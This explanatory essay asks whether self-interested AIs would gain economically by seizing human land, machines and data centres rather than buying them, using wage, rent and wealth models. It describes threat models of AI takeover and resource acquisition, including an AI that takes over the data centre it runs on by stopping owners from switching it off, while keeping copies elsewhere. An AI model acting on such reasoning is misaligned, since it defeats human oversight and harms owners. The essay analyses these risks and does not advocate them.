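# Would Self-Interested AIs Gain by Seizing Land and Capital from Humans?

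## The argument and the economics it uses

People own nearly all of the world's land, factories and computers, but most people live on what they earn by working. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems did almost every useful job for less than a person can live on, people would have to live on income from what they own, or on payments from those who own more. Some writers conclude that AI systems indifferent to human welfare would then gain more by seizing human property than by trading for it, as the short essay *AGI & War* argues. Others think that AI systems would often gain more by respecting property. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, for example, Thompson (2026) models a dominant AI that takes only part of what people produce so that they keep producing.

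The AI in this dispute is self-interested, meaning it pursues its own goals and does not value human welfare for its own sake. Expropriation, or seizure, means taking property without the owner's consent or fair payment. Economics can largely explain which actions would benefit a self-interested AI, but whether actual AI systems would have such motives is an empirical question.

### The argument step by step

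The argument has five premises and a conclusion. Each premise turns on questions of its own.

1. AIs can do nearly all work more cheaply than people. Are there tasks for which somebody would still pay a human?
2. Human labour therefore earns little. What would a wage be worth beside cheap AI labour, and could a person live on it?
3. Humans still own valuable land and capital. Would they keep it long enough for anyone to steal it, or lose it first through sales, debts and fading control?
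4. AIs want those resources and can take them. Would AI systems really be self-interested, and are land and machines easier to seize than people are?
5. Seizing costs less than buying. Does fighting pay better than a bargain? Would a dominant AI want to keep humans productive? Would seizure endanger the AIs' own property, and would legal rights give AIs more to lose? Past seizures of land supply some evidence.
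6. So self-interested AIs seize.

If any premise is false, the argument fails, though its conclusion might still be true for some other reason. The conclusion is also about whether seizing property would be profitable, not whether an AI would do it. An AI could seize property at a loss because it misjudged the costs, or pass up a profitable seizure because its training had made it law-abiding.

### A farm without farmhands

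Economists traditionally sort the inputs to production into labour, land and capital. Labour is work, mainly by humans. Land covers sites, minerals, energy sources and other natural resources whose supply people can barely increase. Capital consists of produced assets, such as factories, robots and computer chips, that are used to make other things. For example, a wheat farm might use ten farmhands, a hundred hectares of land, and some tractors and barns to harvest 1,000 tonnes a year.

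The marginal product of an input is the extra output gained from one more unit of it. If nine farmhands harvest 940 tonnes and ten harvest 1,000, the tenth has a marginal product of 60 tonnes. A farmer who paid more than 60 would lose on the hire, and one who paid much less would lose the worker to a neighbour. Each worker's wage therefore settles near 60 tonnes, or about 600 for all ten. If the tractors and barns cost 150 tonnes a year to hire, the remaining 250 go to the landowner as rent, which is income from owning something in fixed supply.

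Now a machine comes on the market that does a farmhand's whole job for 5 tonnes a year, including energy, repairs and replacement. No farmer will pay a person more than that for the same work. If subsistence, the least income on which a human can stay alive, is 10 tonnes a year, a person can no longer live on farm wages. For simplicity, this example assumes that the farm has work for only ten machines and that the harvest stays the same.

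| Share of the harvest, in tonnes a year | With ten farmhands | With ten machines |
|---|---|---|
| Farmhands | 600 | 0 |
| Cost of the new machines | 0 | 50 |
| Tractors and barns | 150 | 150 |
| Landowner | 250 | 800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The landowner gains because land is the only input in fixed supply. Every tenant can get machines for 5 tonnes, so tenants bid against each other for land until rent takes up what used to go to wages. The landowner is now a rentier, someone who lives on income from property rather than work, and a farmhand who owned no land has no income.

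The landowner receives those 800 tonnes through property rights, which are the rights to use the farm, keep others off it, collect its income and sell it. The soil would grow the same wheat for a different owner, but the deed is a financial claim, which has value only while others honour it. An AI that wanted the farm could rent it, buy it or seize it. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a lasting income of 800 tonnes a year is worth 800 ÷ 0.05 = 16,000 tonnes today, compared with 5,000 before the machines came. Automation has reduced the value of the farmhands' labour and, at an unchanged interest rate, more than tripled the value of the land.

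Whether to seize the farm is then a comparison of costs. Let *F* be the one-off cost of the fight, *G* the yearly cost of guarding the farm afterwards, *L* the yearly loss from partners who no longer trust the new owner, *r* the interest rate and *P* the price. Seizing beats buying when

*F* + (*G* + *L*) ÷ *r* < *P*.

If the fight uses 1,000 tonnes, guards use 100 a year and the AI loses no trust, seizing the land takes 3,000 tonnes in total and buying it takes 16,000. If the AI also loses 700 tonnes a year in spoiled dealings, the total for seizure rises to 17,000, so an AI with no concern for the landowner would buy. These numbers are invented, but most of the disagreement is over *L*, the yearly loss from spoiled dealings, and over what else belongs on the left-hand side. Few writers on either side doubt that a powerful enough AI could win the fight.

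In a whole economy, the gains might go to someone other than landowners. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, write output as *Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*)), where *F* and *G* are now functions, *K* is physical capital, including computers and robots, *H* is human thinking work and *AI* is the software. Hardware and thinking are complements, so each is of little use without the other. Once software can replace people in every essential task, thinking becomes abundant and hardware becomes the bottleneck. In a simple case of their formula, output is the harmonic mean of hardware and thinking. With 100 units of each, output is 100 and the owners of hardware receive half of it. If thinking rises to 1,000 units while hardware stays at 100, output rises only to about 182, and hardware owners receive 91 per cent of it. With 10,000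 units of thinking, they receive 99 per cent.

In the limit, human labour and AI software both earn a zero share of output. An AI that owned only its own skill would therefore end up much like the farmhand, with many competitors and low pay. It would have to own hardware to become rich. Growiec and colleagues do not include land as a separate input, but they say that a human economy and an AI economy on one finite planet might come into conflict over energy, land or minerals, and that a sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property rights. They do not work out whether the AI would gain from seizing property.

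The premise that humans own land and capital is also misleading, because few humans own much of either. Growiec and colleagues give Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, on a scale from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person has everything). People without property would lose their wages whether or not AIs seized anything. Secure property rights would help them only if owners or governments shared some of the income from property with them.

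### Why an AI would want land and machines

An AI doesn't need food, and its final goal may have nothing to do with wealth. The usual explanation of why it would want resources anyway goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro 2008) describes several "drives", meaning tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will show unless something explicitly counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) gives the example of a robot that wants only to win chess games against good players. It would win more games with more computing power for its search or more money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It also has a reason to hurry, because it can use resources for longer if it acquires them early, and others can't take them first.

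Omohundro expects such systems to acquire what others own "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". A drive for resources can explain why an AI would want a farm, but not whether it would rent, buy or seize it. Omohundro's reasoning therefore supports the premise that AIs want human resources, but gives little support to the premise that seizing them is the cheaper way to get them.

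The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its common name, the instrumental convergence thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that some intermediate aims would help an agent towards so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Acquiring resources is one such aim, because mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose, including defences and spare copies of the agent. Modest goals are less safe than they seem. An AI built to make 32 paperclips could finish the job and then gather more resources to keep rechecking the count, so long as doing so had no drawback that mattered to it and it had no better use for its effort.

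Bostrom allows that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily obtain them or put them to use. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares later called Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical, and set out to express them in a formal model.

None of these examples involves hatred of people. A malicious AI would value harm to humans for its own sake, so it might seize the farm even if it lost 17,000 tonnes by doing so. A self-interested AI places no value on harming or sparing the landowner, so it seizes property only as long as it gains by doing so.

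In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI risk for many years, argues that indifferent AIs would harm humans even for a tiny gain. He imagines superintelligences (AIs far more capable than any human) that surround the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that sunlight still reached the Earth would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of their energy. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault does not hand over $77 for a purpose that doesn't interest him. This is a good answer to anyone who hopes that AIs will spare people merely because doing so takes little energy. But the same comparison makes the Earth's sunlight worth only $77 to the AIs, so an indifferent AI would leave it alone if taking it meant a damaging fight or a quarrel with other AIs.

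### One AI or many

Bostrom calls a superintelligence a singleton if it faces no significant rivals or opposition and so can decide world policy alone. In deciding whether to seize the farm, a singleton would consider human resistance and the loss of anything useful that humans still produced, but it would have no neighbours whose trust it could lose. The blogger guive similarly argues in *The case for AI property rights* that where only one agent matters, it doesn't need rules that let many agents live together and has no self-interested reason to leave human property alone.

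If a hundred AIs each own a farm, one that seizes the human's land has to consider how the other ninety-nine will respond. They might punish it, rob it in turn, or join in. Rivalry can also hurt the human owner, because the head start that Omohundro describes is worth most when somebody else is about to take the same land. And if the hundred AIs could agree to rob humans and never each other, the human would face something very like a singleton. Bostrom warned in 2012 that the presence of other powerful AIs complicated his thesis in ways nobody yet fully understood.

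Much therefore depends on how AI develops. A lone dominant AI is easiest to imagine if one system improves its own software so fast that nobody else can keep up. guive's personal estimate of the chance of such a software-driven explosion is 5 to 10 per cent, based on data that guive calls extremely noisy. Even without an explosion, one AI or one coalition could become dominant slowly.

### Hanson's reliance on shared law

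Omohundro thought that many AIs with simple goals would behave like human sociopaths, and pointed out that laws and their enforcement usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm. He wanted AIs to have cooperative goals as well. The economist Robin Hanson had already argued for relying almost entirely on law. In October 2009, after some two dozen experts at a workshop mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, he replied in *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) that they had missed the larger point.

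Hanson compares humanity to a person who has to move abroad. Somebody of working age looks for a country where their skills are in demand, good things are cheap, and theft and violence are kept in check. Few would choose a country by reading surveys of its inhabitants' values. A retiree cares less about the demand for their skills but still cares a great deal about theft. In Hanson's view, robots somewhat more capable than people would be like productive immigrants, and robots vastly more capable would be like the natives of the country where humanity retires. If the robots kept the peace with humans by the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings in a very rich world, though they might not be central to it.

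Hanson grants that human labour would be worth little and that people would live on their property, but still rejects the conclusion. His position depends on humans and AIs living under the same law. His comparison with retirees in existing countries tacitly assumes the protections those retirees have. They vote, they have relatives of working age, and most workers want the rules to hold because they expect to be old one day, whereas no AI expects to become human. In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that if engineers can build robots to obey the law, they can presumably give them other good values too. Another replied that a shared law would have to include effective ways to prevent centralised power. The second objection is more serious for self-interested AIs, because a law that protects humans only as a by-product of protecting AIs from each other gives no protection against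 a singleton, and little against AIs that can keep one law for themselves and another for people.

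## What human labour would be worth beside cheap AI labour

Hanson and the writers who fear seizure agree that human labour would earn little once AIs could do nearly every job. In the wheat farm example, cheap machines held the wage down to 5 tonnes a year, but the farm had room for only ten machines. Anyone with enough chips can copy an AI worker, and as the copies multiply, they change the value of land as well as the wage.

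### How copying sets the wage and the rent

Take an island that grows wheat with only land and labour. Its yearly harvest is

*Y* = *A* · *T*^α · *L*^(1−α),

where *T* is the fixed amount of land, *L* is now the amount of labour, *A* is the level of technology, and α is the share of the harvest that landowners receive in a competitive market. Labour comes from *H* humans and *N* AIs. One AI does the work of φ humans, so *L* = *H* + φ*N*, and each AI costs *c* tonnes of wheat a year to run.

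A human's wage equals the marginal product of labour, which for this formula is

*w* = (1 − α) · *Y* ÷ *L*.

An AI earns φ*w*. As long as φ*w* is more than *c*, somebody can profit by running another copy. But every copy works the same land as all the others, so each one lowers *w* a little. Copying stops when φ*w* has fallen to *c*, and the human wage settles at

*w* = *c* ÷ φ.

A human then earns exactly what it would cost to get the same work from AIs. Putting this wage back into the first two formulas gives the amount of labour on the island:

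*L* = *T* · [(1 − α) · *A* · φ ÷ *c*]^(1/α).

If α is 0.2, the exponent 1/α is 5. Halving the cost of AI work therefore halves the wage and multiplies labour by 2^5, or 32. Output rises by a factor of 32^0.8, or 16. Rent rises by the same factor because landowners always receive a fifth of the harvest. The table shows three halvings on an island with 100 people, each of whom needs 10 tonnes a year to stay alive.

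| Human wage, *c* ÷ φ (tonnes a year) | Labour (in human workers) | Harvest (tonnes) | Land rent (tonnes) | Human wages as a share of the harvest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100 | 8,000 | 1,600 | 80% |
| 32 | 3,200 | 128,000 | 25,600 | 2.5% |
| 16 | 102,400 | 2,048,000 | 409,600 | 0.08% |
| 8 | 3,276,800 | 32,768,000 | 6,553,600 | 0.002% |

In the last row, a worker can no longer live on the wage. But if the hundred people owned the land equally, each would also receive 65,536 tonnes of rent, up from 16 at the start. The AIs earn just enough to cover their running costs, so nearly all the surplus goes to the landowners. An AI that took the whole island would gain about 6.5 million tonnes a year and lose human work worth at most 800 tonnes.

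The wage eventually settles at a level that doesn't depend on technology, *A*. A better way of growing wheat raises wages at first, but it also makes it profitable to run more AI copies, until the wage falls back to *c* ÷ φ. Thomas Malthus described a similar process in human populations. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace people at every task. The article allows that wages may rise for many years, because AIs would also speed up research and could improve technology faster than their growing numbers pushed wages down. But progress can't continue at a steady rate for ever. Even 1 per cent a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The article gives odds of roughly one in three that human wages will fall below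 subsistence before 2045, and two in three within a century. These odds are one forecaster's guesses, informed by the model but not calculated from it.

The result depends on land being scarce. If somebody could duplicate all of Earth's land, machines and workers, output would double and wages would stay the same. Wages fall on the island because only the number of workers grows.

The size of the effect also depends on α. If landowners received half the harvest, halving the cost of AI work would multiply labour by only 4 and output by 2. If they received a twentieth, labour would grow about a millionfold. Growth that large can't happen at a constant *c*, because AIs need energy and sites too, so their running cost would rise long before then.

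### Measuring the cost of an AI in land

Suppose, then, that land is all an AI costs. It needs *a* hectares for its solar panels and its building, and a hectare rents for *ρ* tonnes a year, so *c* = *ρa* and the human wage is *ρa* ÷ φ. A human needs *h* hectares for food, which cost *ρh*. The wage covers the food only if *ρa* ÷ φ is at least *ρh*. The rent cancels, which leaves

*a* ÷ φ ≥ *h*.

A human can live on wages only if AIs doing the same work use at least as much land as the human needs. Higher land prices don't change this, because they raise wages and food prices in the same proportion.

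Rough figures show how the test might come out. The world has about 1.6 billion hectares of cropland for a little over 8 billion people, or about 2,000 square metres per person. A solar farm generates around 10 watts per square metre of site, averaged over day and night, so a steady kilowatt needs about 100 square metres.

The electricity an AI needs is much less certain. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* starts from the number of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, in a day's work. Its central inputs are about 12 million tokens per eight-hour workday and a price of $1.40 per million tokens. About 60 per cent of that price covers running the model, and 12 per cent of the running cost is electricity at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour. This works out to about 20 kilowatt-hours a day, or 5,000 over 250 working days, which is a year's output from about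 57 square metres of solar farm. The land that feeds one person could therefore power about 35 AIs, each doing one person's work.

The human fails the test by a wide margin on these figures, but the result depends heavily on the assumed token use and price. The same article first assumed 140 million tokens a day at $5 per million. With the other inputs unchanged, those figures would give about 2,400 square metres, and the human would pass. The author lowered both figures after seeing data from real AI workflows, mostly of the kind an office analyst does, but warns that harder work might take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens a day. At the lower price, the human would break even at about 420 million tokens a day.

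Humans could also need less land than they use now. Much cropland grows animal feed and fuel, and a person on a plant diet might need only 500 square metres of good land, though that is still nine times what the AI uses. Crops also convert sunlight into food inefficiently. If factories could turn solar electricity into food at 10 per cent efficiency, about 120 square metres could feed a person, which is only twice what the AI uses. A robot body would add to the land an AI needs for physical work.

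For now, land and electricity are a small part of what an AI costs. In the estimate above, a day's tokens sell for about $17, including $1.20 for electricity. A person paid $17 a day would earn several times the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, but far too little to live on in a rich country. Expensive chips would keep human wages from falling further even where the land test fails, until chips became cheap or land became very expensive.

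### What comparative advantage guarantees

A common reply is that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, meaning that they give up less of other goods to make it than AIs do. Suppose an AI can bake 60 loaves or sew 60 shirts in a day, while a human can bake 6 loaves or sew 2 shirts. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one shirt for every loaf it bakes, while the human gives up only a third of a shirt. The human therefore has the comparative advantage in bread.

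If they trade at two-thirds of a shirt per loaf, the human can bake 6 loaves, trade 3 for 2 shirts and keep 3. Working alone, the human would have needed the whole day to sew the shirts and would have had no bread. The AI spends a thirtieth of its day on the shirts and gets bread that would have taken it a twentieth of a day to bake. Both gain, as they would at any rate between a third of a shirt and one shirt per loaf.

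However, the human can't bake without a field and an oven. If these rent for 1 loaf a day, the human has 5 left. If AIs bid the rent up to 5 loaves, the human has 1 left, and a person who needs 2 to survive will starve. The human's comparative advantage in bread hasn't changed. Epoch AI notes that the principle of comparative advantage is consistent with any wage, however low. The principle does guarantee that people with their own field and oven lose nothing by trading, because owning these lets them refuse to trade and live as before.

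The principle also takes the number of traders as given. It compares the same AI and human with and without trade, and leaves out the possibility that the AI uses the human's land to run more AIs. On the central figures above, an AI that owned 2,000 square metres of land could use it to feed one human worker or power 35 AI workers. Unless the human's work is special in some way, the AI does better without the human. If the human owns the land, the AI must first rent, buy or seize it, and comparative advantage doesn't show which is cheapest.

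It is doubtful that AIs would leave any kind of work entirely to humans. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, points out that the theory doesn't require both sides to specialise. When one country is much larger than the other, it makes both goods and sets their relative price. With a million AIs and a hundred humans, the humans' 600 loaves a day wouldn't meet demand, so the AIs would bake as well. A loaf would then sell for one shirt, because an AI can make either in the same time, and a human's day would be worth a tenth of an AI's day. This is the island's wage with φ equal to 10.

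### Ricardo on machinery

David Ricardo, the economist who made comparative advantage famous, came to believe that machines could impoverish workers. Krugman (2026) recounts in *Technology, Capital and Skills* that Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that there was little to worry about, but changed his mind two years later in the third edition of his main book, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In a new chapter, "On Machinery", he called the replacement of human labour by machines "often very injurious" to workers.

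He imagined a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes on wages. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000 a year, so the capitalist makes £2,000 and spends it. One year he sets half of the workers to build a machine. At the end of that year he has a machine worth £7,500 and necessaries worth another £7,500. After taking his usual £2,000 he has only £5,500 left for next year's wages. He is as rich as before and makes the same profit, but he can employ fewer than half as many people.

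Owners live on what is left after paying for production, which Ricardo called the net produce. Workers depend on the gross produce, everything the country makes. A machine can increase the net produce while reducing the gross produce, and owners will still install it.

Ricardo's second example is closer to the land test. A farmer who employs a hundred men finds that the food for fifty of them would bring a larger harvest if he fed it to horses. He switches to horses, and the country then has more people than it can support unless the extra income is large enough to employ the men elsewhere. Engines later replaced horses in the same way. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out that all these horses could still have been employed at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed.

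Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery. He expected it to arrive gradually, and he thought owners would save much of their higher profits and eventually use them to hire more people. He also thought a country that rejected machines would drive its capital abroad and lose even more jobs. But his argument relied on the fact that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", which would no longer be true after full automation. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) argues that automation can raise wages only when it comes with new tasks for people or enough hiring in related industries. If AIs could also do the new tasks, workers would lose much of that protection.

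### Recent models of wages after full automation

Economists have returned to Ricardo's question since 2024, and they disagree much more about wages than about labour's share of income. In Restrepo's model, computing power can do any task at a finite cost, and its supply grows without limit. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Producing energy and food are likely examples. AIs end up doing all the bottleneck work. Humans may keep some other work, such as crafts or hospitality, but only while they do it for less than the AIs would cost.

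A worker in this model earns *A* × CEU, where *A* is the extra output from one more unit of computing power and CEU is the computing power needed to replace the worker at the hardest task they can do. The wage never falls to zero, because a chip that replaces a person can't do something else at the same time. But labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10^18 operations per second and that all computers together might one day perform 10^54. Ten billion human brains would then add one part in 10^26 to that total.

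Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. This argument holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI also needs land, and its members would have to outbid AIs for it. Restrepo acknowledges this, but answers that wages and land rents together would still rise, because people own the land. In the island table, too, total human income rises enormously while wages collapse, so people in such an economy prosper only if they keep their land.

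In *Discussion*, a published reply, Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) question how scarce such other resources would be. They point out that materials such as rare earth minerals might limit growth whatever AI can do. They also note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, a comparison that doesn't show that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation.

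How wages would change along the way is even less clear. In Restrepo's model, they adjust smoothly if chips are the constraint, because firms automate each task only when they can spare the computing power. If chips are plentiful and software is the constraint, the last task that a group of workers can do may disappear overnight, and their pay drops at once to the cost of an AI. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), fewer tasks need a human near the end of the process, but AI tools make people more productive at those that remain. Wages could therefore hold up for a while if the tools improved faster than the tasks disappeared.

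There is some evidence that the early stages of automation help workers. *Resolving the Automation Paradox* examines a competitive economy in which doubling every input doubles output, and finds that wages first rise and then fall as labour's share of income declines. It estimates that the United States and eleven other industrial countries are all still in the phase where further automation should raise wages. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence of what wages will be after full automation.

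Some jobs might also resist automation for a long time. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that walking, seeing and grasping are much harder for computers than mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this into Restrepo's framework by assuming that physical tasks take much more computing power to automate. If they take enough relative to the computing power available, people keep the physical bottleneck jobs and a positive share of income even as the economy grows. People keep these jobs permanently only if machines can never do the work or computing power stops growing. Growiec and colleagues likewise expect that a shortage of robots may benefit manual workers for a time at the expense of office workers.

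Low wages wouldn't have to mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that wages may fall below subsistence while living standards rise sharply, because people also receive income from investments. This requires people to have investments, and whether owners would keep theirs was in dispute in 2026. In the United States, publicly traded shares are even more unequally held than wealth as a whole, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9 according to figures that Growiec and colleagues cite.

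### Work that people want from people

People may go on paying for some things because a human does them. Thompson and colleagues give the example of sport, which owes much of its value to human struggle and achievement. Demand of this kind could in theory keep labour's share of income high however good machines became. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how with a simple formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

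*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)),

where *K* is the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* is the quantity of human services, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can give ten times as much satisfaction as human services in total, but each further unit of them adds less. Prices follow the satisfaction from the last unit. If *L* stays at 1, human services receive 9 per cent of spending when *K* is 1, 52 per cent when *K* is 5 and 99 per cent when *K* is 10. People with warehouses full of machine-made goods would spend nearly everything on concerts.

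The essay argues that this probably won't happen. Beaches, historical artefacts and natural resources are scarce too, and they would compete with human services for the same spending. Concerts also take time, so an evening with a human performer would mean missing whatever machines could offer by then. Above all, people keep inventing new goods. In 1940 the original Coca-Cola had more than half of the American market for fizzy drinks. Nobody else can make it, but its share has fallen to less than a fifth because other companies introduced alternatives. The American arts, entertainment and recreation industry pays out less than 0.6 per cent of national income in wages.

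The evidence here is mostly analogy, as the essay admits, and some people might always pay a great deal to watch a human footballer. But that demand comes from human customers with money. Ricardo made a similar point in arguing that workers should want landlords to spend their income on servants rather than on luxuries, since servants' wages support more people. A self-interested AI has no reason to want a human waiter or singer. If AIs came to own most of the land and capital, demand for these human services would shrink because the people who enjoy them would have less to spend. Such jobs could therefore add to people's incomes in a society that had kept its property, but they would do little to protect that property.

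### How much work AI can do now

Full automation is still some way off. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in "Remote Labor Index" in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2" that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent. The best system still fell short on more than half of the projects, and the index covers only work that a freelancer can do on a computer.

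Where AI can do a task, it is often far cheaper than a person. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated that an hour's debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, and that GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. At prices like these, *c* ÷ φ is already low for some tasks. These prices don't yet set the general wage, because most workers can move to tasks that AIs do badly.

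AI companies also lack the chips to replace everyone. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computers for running models, equivalent to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, could do the work of 7 million people on tasks that AI could handle, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million. Replacing some 3.5 billion workers would take 500 times as much computing power, going by the central estimate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's chip supply is outside the leading laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in the year before November 2026. At that pace, a 500-fold increase would take about four years.

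Growth may well slow before then. Thompson and colleagues show that the yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent around 2000 to 8 per cent by 2013, although the parallel chips that AI uses have improved faster. They add that automating a task can be possible long before it is worth the money. One study they cite found that people would remain cheaper for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year.

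Energy would also slow the growth of AI labour. At 20 kilowatt-hours a day, AIs that matched the world's 3.5 billion workers would use around 17,500 terawatt-hours a year, more than half of the world's current electricity generation. Land would hardly limit them at that stage, because their solar farms would cover about 200,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Great Britain. AI labour would have to reach some 80 times the present human workforce before its solar farms covered as much land as the world's crops. For years before that, chips and power stations would be scarcer than farmland, so a self-interested AI would have more reason to want a data centre than a farm.

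## Why land and machines are easier to seize than people

Whether an AI would gain by stealing a farm or a data centre depends partly on how much of it would survive the theft. This point is central to *AGI and War*, a reply on the forum LessWrong to the economist Garett Jones. Jones had implied in a few tweets that today's huge differences in power are evidence that superintelligence won't lead to doom, since powerful countries mostly trade with weak ones instead of destroying them and taking what they have. On this view, if trade is so much more profitable than war, beings even more powerful than today's countries should prefer it too.

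*AGI and War* calls this a reasonable argument based on an incomplete picture. Today most of the value of production goes to people, and people are hard to control. The United States could perhaps conquer Mexico, but Mexico's land and machines wouldn't be worth the trouble. Forcing Mexicans to work would be difficult and would destroy much of what they produce, and the US would lose an important trading partner. Once AI labour is cheap, people live off their property, and "unlike humans, property is easy to steal". The US could then kill Mexico's whole population, human and AI, and run copies of its own AIs there.

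The essay adds that the US would lose little trade by doing so. As on the wheat island, new AI copies would bring Mexico's workforce back to about its previous size. The US could keep trading with these workers and would also own the mines and building sites. The conqueror in this example is a country that uses AIs, not an AI acting for itself, so the argument also applies to human governments.

### What the world's wealth consists of

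*The Changing Wealth of Nations* (World Bank, 2024) estimates each kind of asset's share of world wealth. Human capital is the present value of what the labour force will earn, discounted at 4 per cent a year. Produced capital includes buildings, machines, intellectual property and urban land. The last column of the table shows how the shares would change if wages fell by 90 per cent and all assets other than human capital kept their value.

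| Asset | Share of world wealth in 2020 | Share if wages fell by nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital | 60% | 13% |
| Produced capital | 32% | 70% |
| Farmland, forests, fish and other renewable resources | 6% | 13% |
| Oil, gas, coal and minerals | 2% | 4% |

The World Bank points out that nobody can separate skills from workers and sell them. Skills produce value only when workers choose to use them or hire them out. Slave owners did force people to work, but unlike land, slaves could run away or work badly.

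The last column shows property rising from 40 to 87 per cent of wealth, but this overstates the added danger because a conqueror would get exactly the same property as before. The fall in wages only reduces what a conqueror would lose by killing people or driving them out. The property would be worth more to a conqueror only if rents rose too, as they did on the wheat farm.

The 2020 figures also raise a problem for the Mexican example. If Mexico's wealth resembled the world's, a conqueror who got everything except the people would still take 40 per cent of it, which is a large prize. Part of the answer may be that a war could destroy much of this property. The World Bank values urban land at a flat 24 per cent of produced capital, a rule of thumb from 1998, which makes it 6 to 8 per cent of world wealth. Farmland, minerals and other natural resources bring the total to only about 15 per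 cent. The rest of the 40 per cent is mostly buildings and equipment.

*A Modern Peace* (2016) gives another reason industrialised countries fight less. Drawing on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, it argues that they can gain more by investing at home than by conquering land abroad. The same would hold for AIs as long as building new chips and power stations brought in more than taking existing ones. It would hold less well once land became the scarce resource, because investment doesn't produce more land.

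Some evidence links natural resource wealth to war. According to an opinion article in The Hill, most remaining wars are in regions where resources make up an outsized share of wealth. In the low-income countries most at risk of civil conflict, natural capital averages just under half of total capital. That pattern fits the argument in *AGI and War*, but poverty and weak government could explain much of it.

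### How much of each asset survives

The earlier comparison between seizing and buying assumed that the farm came through the fight undamaged. Let *V* be what an asset is worth to the AI when intact, and *s* the share of that value that survives seizure. The AI then loses (1 − *s*) · *V* in damage, and seizing beats buying when

*F* + (*G* + *L*) ÷ *r* + (1 − *s*) · *V* < *P*.

In the farm example, assuming no loss of trust, the fight and the guards cost 3,000 tonnes, while *V* and *P* are both 16,000. The AI could ruin four-fifths of the farm and still do better than if it had bought it. If the same fight were over an asset worth 4,000 tonnes, more than three-quarters of the asset would have to survive. Fragility therefore protects an asset well only if the asset is worth little compared with the cost of the fight, or if almost nothing would survive.

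| Asset | What survives seizure | What the owner can destroy or hide | Effect on future supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and minerals | Nearly everything | Wells, mines and buildings, but not the site or the deposit | None for land, less exploration for minerals |
| Energy plants | Most of the plant, if it stays connected to its customers | Turbines, panels and cables, though the owner can't hide a plant | Fewer new plants |
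| Factories | Machines, but perhaps not suppliers or software | Controls and key parts | Fewer new factories |
| Data centres | The building and power supply, and any working chips | Chips, data and passwords | Fewer new chips, while old ones go out of date |
| Firms that depend on staff | Little, if the staff leave and nobody can replace them | Knowledge, which leaves with the staff | Fewer new firms |
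| Financial claims | Nothing, unless others honour the new holder | Records, and sometimes the claim itself | Less lending and investment |

Data centres pack a great deal of capital into a small space and need steady power and cooling. An owner who expected to lose one could wipe the machines, smash the chips or cut the power, and anyone else with a grudge could attack it afterwards. *Tom Davidson's Shortform* treats the threat of such attacks as a bargaining tool for weaker countries, which would leave American data centres alone and cooperate economically if the US designed its superintelligence to refuse to crush them. An AI that seized data centres would face the same threat from everyone it had robbed, though a thousand hectares of desert would be a much poorer target.

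Unlike other thieves, an AI may already be running on the machines it wants. It might then take over a data centre without an assault if it could stop the owner from switching the machines off or changing the passwords. If the attempt failed, the AI could lose its own hardware, though having copies elsewhere would reduce that risk. A thief that only wanted software could copy it without depriving the owner of it, and deleting the original wouldn't undo the theft.

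Financial claims are the hardest to seize by force. If an AI changed a company's share register, it would gain nothing unless managers, courts and buyers accepted the change. It could instead take the factory, which would leave the shareholders with worthless shares. People who own shares in an AI economy therefore depend on somebody to keep the company's machines safe and somebody to make the company pay its shareholders.

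### Why seizure reduces the supply of capital but not of land

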